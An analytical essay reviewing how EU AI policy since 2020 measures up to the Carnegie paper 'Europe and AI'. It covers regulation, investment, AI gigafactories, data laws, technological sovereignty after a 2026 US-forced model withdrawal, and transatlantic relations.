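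There is also little reason to think that European firms are best placed to supply trustworthy AI. Their knowledge of local rules, languages and regulators helps, but compliance requires lawyers, documents and tests that cost a large company proportionally less than a small one, and the largest AI companies are American. Europeans may prefer a domestic supplier because they worry about depending on the United States. That gives European firms a commercial opening, but it comes from their nationality rather than from the AI Act.

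### Whether the rules slowed European firms

Some critics go further and argue that regulation has set European firms back. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case for this view in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, where he blamed inconsistent and restrictive rules for many of the EU's difficulties. Others add that strict rules deter investors and slow the adoption of new models.

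The GDPR offers the best evidence, because it has been in force since 2018. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This fits the concern in the Carnegie paper that privacy rules would hold back new products. But the law also applied to foreign developers with European users, so the study does not show that European firms lost ground to American ones.

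Csernatoni thinks Europe can have both regulation and innovation. She sees a fragmented market, cautious investors and reliance on foreign cloud companies as greater obstacles than regulation, and she attributes the lead of the United States and China to investment and computing power. She also thinks critics overstate the harm done by the GDPR. She argues that strict privacy rules can make people more willing to share good data and push firms towards new techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place. She and her co-authors took a less favourable view of the GDPR in 2020.

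The timing supports Csernatoni on the main point. North America was already investing about five and a half times as much in AI as Europe in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied and five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have still not begun. Regulation therefore cannot have caused the original gap, although it may have made the gap harder to close. Csernatoni concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors before they start. Rules can do this kind of damage years before they take effect, and a long postponement prolongs the uncertainty.

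Csernatoni's larger worry is that the EU is now giving up rules without fixing the obstacles that matter more. Her main example is the proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission abandoned in 2025. It would have introduced a presumption of causality, so that people harmed by an AI system would not have had to prove the whole chain of events leading to the damage. The AI Act does not fill this gap because it regulates systems as they enter the market. Critics thought the directive overlapped with existing liability laws and would add costs. Csernatoni warned that dropping it left victims with fewer remedies, and that deregulation could weaken the Brussels effect and the EU's position in international negotiations.

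She is probably right about credibility, because a foreign government has less reason to copy a law that the EU itself keeps postponing. But South Korea and American states have passed their own AI laws while the EU hesitates, so a loss of European influence need not leave the world without rules. The present arrangement serves European firms badly, because they have had to prepare for the high-risk rules but cannot yet show customers that they comply with them.

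### Public trust and international forums

Brattberg and colleagues also wanted citizens to be able to trust their governments' use of AI. They advised public bodies to be open about the data they use, hold public debates and deal with bias in their algorithms. They thought winning people over early was important because trust is "difficult to maintain and easy to lose".

The AI Act makes part of this advice mandatory. From 2 December 2027, public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and report the results to the supervising authority. The Commission was still collecting comments on a draft form for these assessments in November 2026, according to Uuk, so it is too early to say whether they will make officials more careful or only add paperwork.

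The authors advised the EU to promote AI ethics abroad through the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the UN, starting with countries that shared its values, such as Japan, while still engaging with China. The EU has used several of these forums. At a 2026 meeting where a UN scientific panel presented its first report on AI, the Commission's representative called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

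Since then the discussion has moved from ethics towards the safety of the most powerful models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of such models and a possible international oversight body. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, and the EU has not yet persuaded it otherwise. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with American legislators, though she expected it to take time.

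## Investment, data and technological sovereignty

Apart from regulation, much of Brattberg and colleagues' advice was about scale. Since no member state could afford to keep up alone, they wanted the EU to complete the digital single market, fund research and startups jointly, and align the national plans.

### The case for pooling

The digital single market was the most important part of this argument. A startup that could sell in every member state under one set of rules would find customers faster and grow larger. Foreign investors would take more interest, and researchers would have better reasons to stay. Several governments were also considering their own AI laws, which would have created new barriers, though the AI Act has since removed most of that danger.

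The sums under discussion in 2020 were small for such an ambitious argument. EU research funding for AI had risen by 70% to 1.5 billion euros over three years, or 500 million a year, about what Germany alone planned to spend. The Commission also hoped to attract more than 20 billion euros a year from public and private sources over the next decade. EU research funding at that rate would cover 2.5% of the goal, and the rest depended mostly on governments and investors whom the Commission could not compel to spend.

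Private investment alone has since brought Europe close to that 2018 target, counting British companies. But the United States has pulled much further ahead, so this did little for Europe's relative position.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, criticised the target in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024). Its auditors examined the Coordinated Plan and its April 2021 revision, which the Commission issued nine months after Brattberg and colleagues called for one. They found that the Commission had increased its own research spending on AI but had not drawn in much more private money. It had not updated its investment targets since 2018 or agreed with member states on what each would contribute, and it had no proper system for tracking results. The auditors reported that the gap between American and EU investment more than doubled between 2018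 and 2020.

The audit confirms the doubts about coordination in "Europe and AI", but it also counts against the paper's remedy. The Commission did revise the plan, but the revision changed little because the plan was still not binding.

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Mario Draghi gave a diagnosis close to that of Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova. He blamed a fragmented market and a shortage of risk capital for the failure of European companies to grow. Nearly 30% of the unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi differed mainly in how much investment he called for, an extra 750 to 800 billion euros a year, although this covered the whole economy, including energy and defence.

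The single market still falls short of the one hoped for in the 2020 paper. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries had the same effect on trade in services as a tariff of about 110%. In January 2026 von der Leyen announced "EU Inc", an optional company form that would be valid in every member state, which founders would hardly need if the single market were complete.

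A large member state can attract enormous sums on its own, but it may have to accept foreign owners. In February 2025 Macron announced 109 billion euros of private AI investment in France, more than five times what the Commission was then proposing for its largest computing sites. These were pledges, and much of the money was to come from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Companies can also pool money without EU involvement. In September 2025 the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML put 1.3 billion euros into France's Mistral, the kind of cross-border European investment that "Europe and AI" called for more of.

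### The gigafactories

The EU's largest attempt at pooling resources is InvestAI, a programme to mobilise 200 billion euros that von der Leyen announced in February 2025. It included 20 billion euros for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training AI models, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The plan for these sites closely follows the paper's logic, because few European startups could pay for one themselves.

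By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals for AI gigafactories from 16 member states. The EU adopted the legal framework in early 2026, and the Commission opened bidding on 30 July for up to seven sites. It estimated that each would need at least 4 to 5 billion euros, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), which puts the total for seven at 28 to 35 billion.

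| Part of the gigafactory budget, July 2026 | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| Total the Commission hopes to mobilise | about 30 |
| Public money, from the EU and member states | over 10 |
| Private money | about 20 |
| Already committed | about 1 |

The public share, 10 billion euros, is less solid than some coverage suggested. It includes matching funds from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, whereas Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the full sum as an offer from the EU. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, gave the figure of 1 billion committed and pointed out that the chips would still be American.

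The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, Andrei Stan (2026) reported in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* for the Romanian site HotNews. That looks optimistic. According to Sedlák's article on the Czech bid, *Sliby vs. realita*, the Commission has postponed the application deadline more than once. In mid-November the programme was still caught up in a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 EU budget, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. Private investors may reasonably hesitate to put up two thirds of the cost while governments are still arguing about the rest.

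It is also unclear who would use the sites. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", so the operators will need paying customers, and few European companies train leading models. The gigafactories could also run and adapt existing models for hospitals and manufacturers, which is probably the safer business. But if most of those models were American, public money would fund European sites that run mostly American software on American chips.

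### Data

Brattberg and colleagues worried that privacy rules meant to build trust would also leave European firms short of training data. They added that European data would not be enough even if companies could use all of it, and that the pandemic had shown the value of good data from around the world.

The EU responded first with laws on data sharing. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets conditions under which public bodies can let others reuse protected information, such as health records. It also regulates intermediaries that help companies exchange data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A farmer, for example, can now share a tractor's readings with a repair firm or software company of their choice. The Act also makes it easier to switch cloud providers.

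Alongside these laws, the Commission is supporting "common European data spaces", shared arrangements for exchanging data within a field such as farming, manufacturing or health. The health data space has had its own law since March 2025, but most of the law's provisions on using records for research and innovation will not apply until 2029. That is a long wait in AI, but rushing a system for sharing medical records could destroy the trust it depends on.

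It was still unclear how developers could use personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, accepted that a company could train a model on such data without consent if it had a legitimate interest that people's rights did not outweigh. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users. Companies had waited years to learn that the GDPR was less restrictive than many had feared.

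In November 2025 the Commission proposed to write this "legitimate interest" route into the GDPR, to narrow what counts as personal data and to fold several data laws into the Data Act. This proposal was separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Supporters think it would give developers legal certainty. Privacy groups object that it would weaken a right Europeans already have. They have a point about the narrower definition, which would affect far more than AI training.

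"Europe and AI" was right that European data alone would not be enough for general models, which developers train on text from across the web. But Europe's industrial data, such as records from factories and hospitals, can help adapt a model to a particular job, and foreign developers cannot simply collect it online. Using this data to adapt models is now central to the Commission's strategy, which makes the origin of the underlying model a pressing question.

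### What technological sovereignty means

In February 2020, von der Leyen described technological sovereignty as Europe's capability "to make its own choices". That does not require self-sufficiency, which would mean making everything at home. A hospital that rents an American model, for example, still has a good deal of sovereignty if it could switch to another supplier within a week. Strategic autonomy is broader than either concept because it includes the ability to act independently in foreign policy and defence.

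Brattberg and colleagues supported technological sovereignty within limits. They wanted Europe to build its own capacity, but they thought that at most the United States and China could be fully self-sufficient in AI. Cutting supply chains would hurt Europe because it had so few technology giants. They also advised the EU not to seek a "third way" between the two powers or overemphasize digital sovereignty. It should work with the United States and other democracies on shared principles, starting with a transatlantic working group on AI.

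This was a reasonable balance, but Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova never said which dependencies were tolerable. Buying office software abroad is different from relying on a single foreign supplier for the chips in every data centre. American AI companies also depend on Europe, because Europe's ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the EU some leverage, but using it would mean restricting one of Europe's most successful exporters.

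### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States followed the advice on a working group almost exactly. In June 2021, after Joe Biden had become president, they set up the Trade and Technology Council with ten working groups. "Europe and AI" had predicted that a Democratic administration would be more interested in working with the EU on digital issues.

The council met six times at ministerial level between September 2021 and April 2024. On AI, it produced a joint roadmap for measuring risk and trustworthiness and a shared list of 65 technical terms. Both were useful to specialists, but neither was binding. The council did not bring American law closer to the AI Act, and Donald Trump's administration turned to bargaining over tariffs instead. In August 2025, the EU said in a joint trade statement that it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

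Good relations did not protect Europe from American controls even under Biden. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of AI chips that put ten EU countries in a privileged group and set limits for the other seventeen, including Poland. The rule would have divided the single market that "Europe and AI" wanted to complete, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. A forum for discussing common principles evidently had little power over decisions that Washington considered matters of national security.

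### The June 2026 withdrawal

A more direct test came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For almost three weeks, European customers' access to the models depended on a US decision in which Europeans had no vote.

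Some Europeans concluded that openness had left them exposed. On 30 June, with the models still unavailable, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires" (*America can switch off the world's AI*, 2026). On this view, the Carnegie paper gave bad advice when it warned against stressing sovereignty. It noted that Trump's AI policy might lead to restrictions on data, capital and know-how, but it discussed the damage this could do to the United States, not to its allies.

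The reply is that Europe could never have afforded self-sufficiency. It would have needed its own leading models, data centres to train them, advanced chips for those data centres, and enough money to replace all of it every few years. Even the United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Had the EU tried in 2020, it would probably have spent heavily and still been behind.

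The reply is convincing about self-sufficiency, but it leaves out cheaper kinds of protection. A company can design its software so that it can change models quickly. It can also keep a downloaded copy of an open model, which may be somewhat worse than the best models but which no government can recall. Public bodies could require such a fallback in their contracts. These measures would have kept most services running, though not with a model equal to the two that disappeared. The episode weakens the paper's optimism about Washington more than it weakens the paper's general position.

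### The Dublin meeting and the industrial blueprint

In April 2025, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* still promised that the EU would become a global leader in AI. In September 2026, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced technology itself to get the most value from it. She said Europe should use the data held by its manufacturers, farms and hospitals to solve practical problems, as reported in B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

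Danish researchers disagreed about this. Thomas Bolander, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, said it was dangerous not to control the whole chain. He expects many more algorithmic breakthroughs, which could lead to stronger models that use less energy. If he is right, Europe may be giving up just before the race becomes cheaper to enter. Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School welcomed the change because he thought Europe would spend a fortune on the race and lose. He said American companies had done Europe a favour by going first, though he admitted the risk of dependence. Events in June had shown that this favour could be withdrawn.

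EU leaders discussed the subject in Dublin on 13 November, at their first meeting devoted to AI. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were due to brief them. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, called for faster adoption, fewer critical dependencies and more investment. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty would need at least 500 billion euros, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is about seventeen times the gigafactory budget. She promised a financing proposal for the next meeting, but the Dublin meeting left the investment questions unresolved, Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026) reported in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*.

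On 30 November von der Leyen received a blueprint from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-chief executive of the German software company SAP. He had planned to deliver it in March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was advancing quickly. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), he chose six priority sectors: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. He proposed ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. He also asked for simpler rules, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted finance.

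One goal is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%, but the gigafactories would not achieve this. Seven sites would have about 700,000 chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as three Nvidia H100s, together they would equal only 12% of the world capacity that Stanford HAI has already counted, and that total is growing fast. Private companies would have to build most of the rest, and the largest cloud companies operating in Europe are American.

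Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If the gigafactories are on schedule, they would open at about the time his deadline expires. Some of his recommendations could move faster, especially those on data and certification, which need less construction. The Commission has so far promised only to review the recommendations, though a week earlier it proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to help close the investment gap, as part of a planned law on quantum technology.

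### Britain, sensitive technology and defence

Most of what Brattberg and colleagues recommended on the UK has happened, though slowly. A dispute over Northern Ireland kept British researchers out of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for three years, but since January 2024 they have been able to compete for its grants on nearly equal terms. The Commission has also renewed until December 2031 the decisions that let personal data flow freely to the UK.

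Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova were also right to expect more scrutiny of foreign investors. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on rules that require every member state to screen investments in sensitive fields, including AI. The earlier system left this decision to each government. In 2021 the EU updated its export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities still issue the licences, so a determined buyer may look for the most lenient authority.

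"Europe and AI" found military AI missing from the debate on strategic autonomy in 2020, but it has become a priority since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Defence Fund sets aside 4 to 8% of its budget for disruptive technologies, and the Commission's defence white paper of March 2025 listed AI among the capabilities Europe most needed. The Carnegie paper also called for a military doctrine for using AI, but that remains mainly the responsibility of national governments and NATO.
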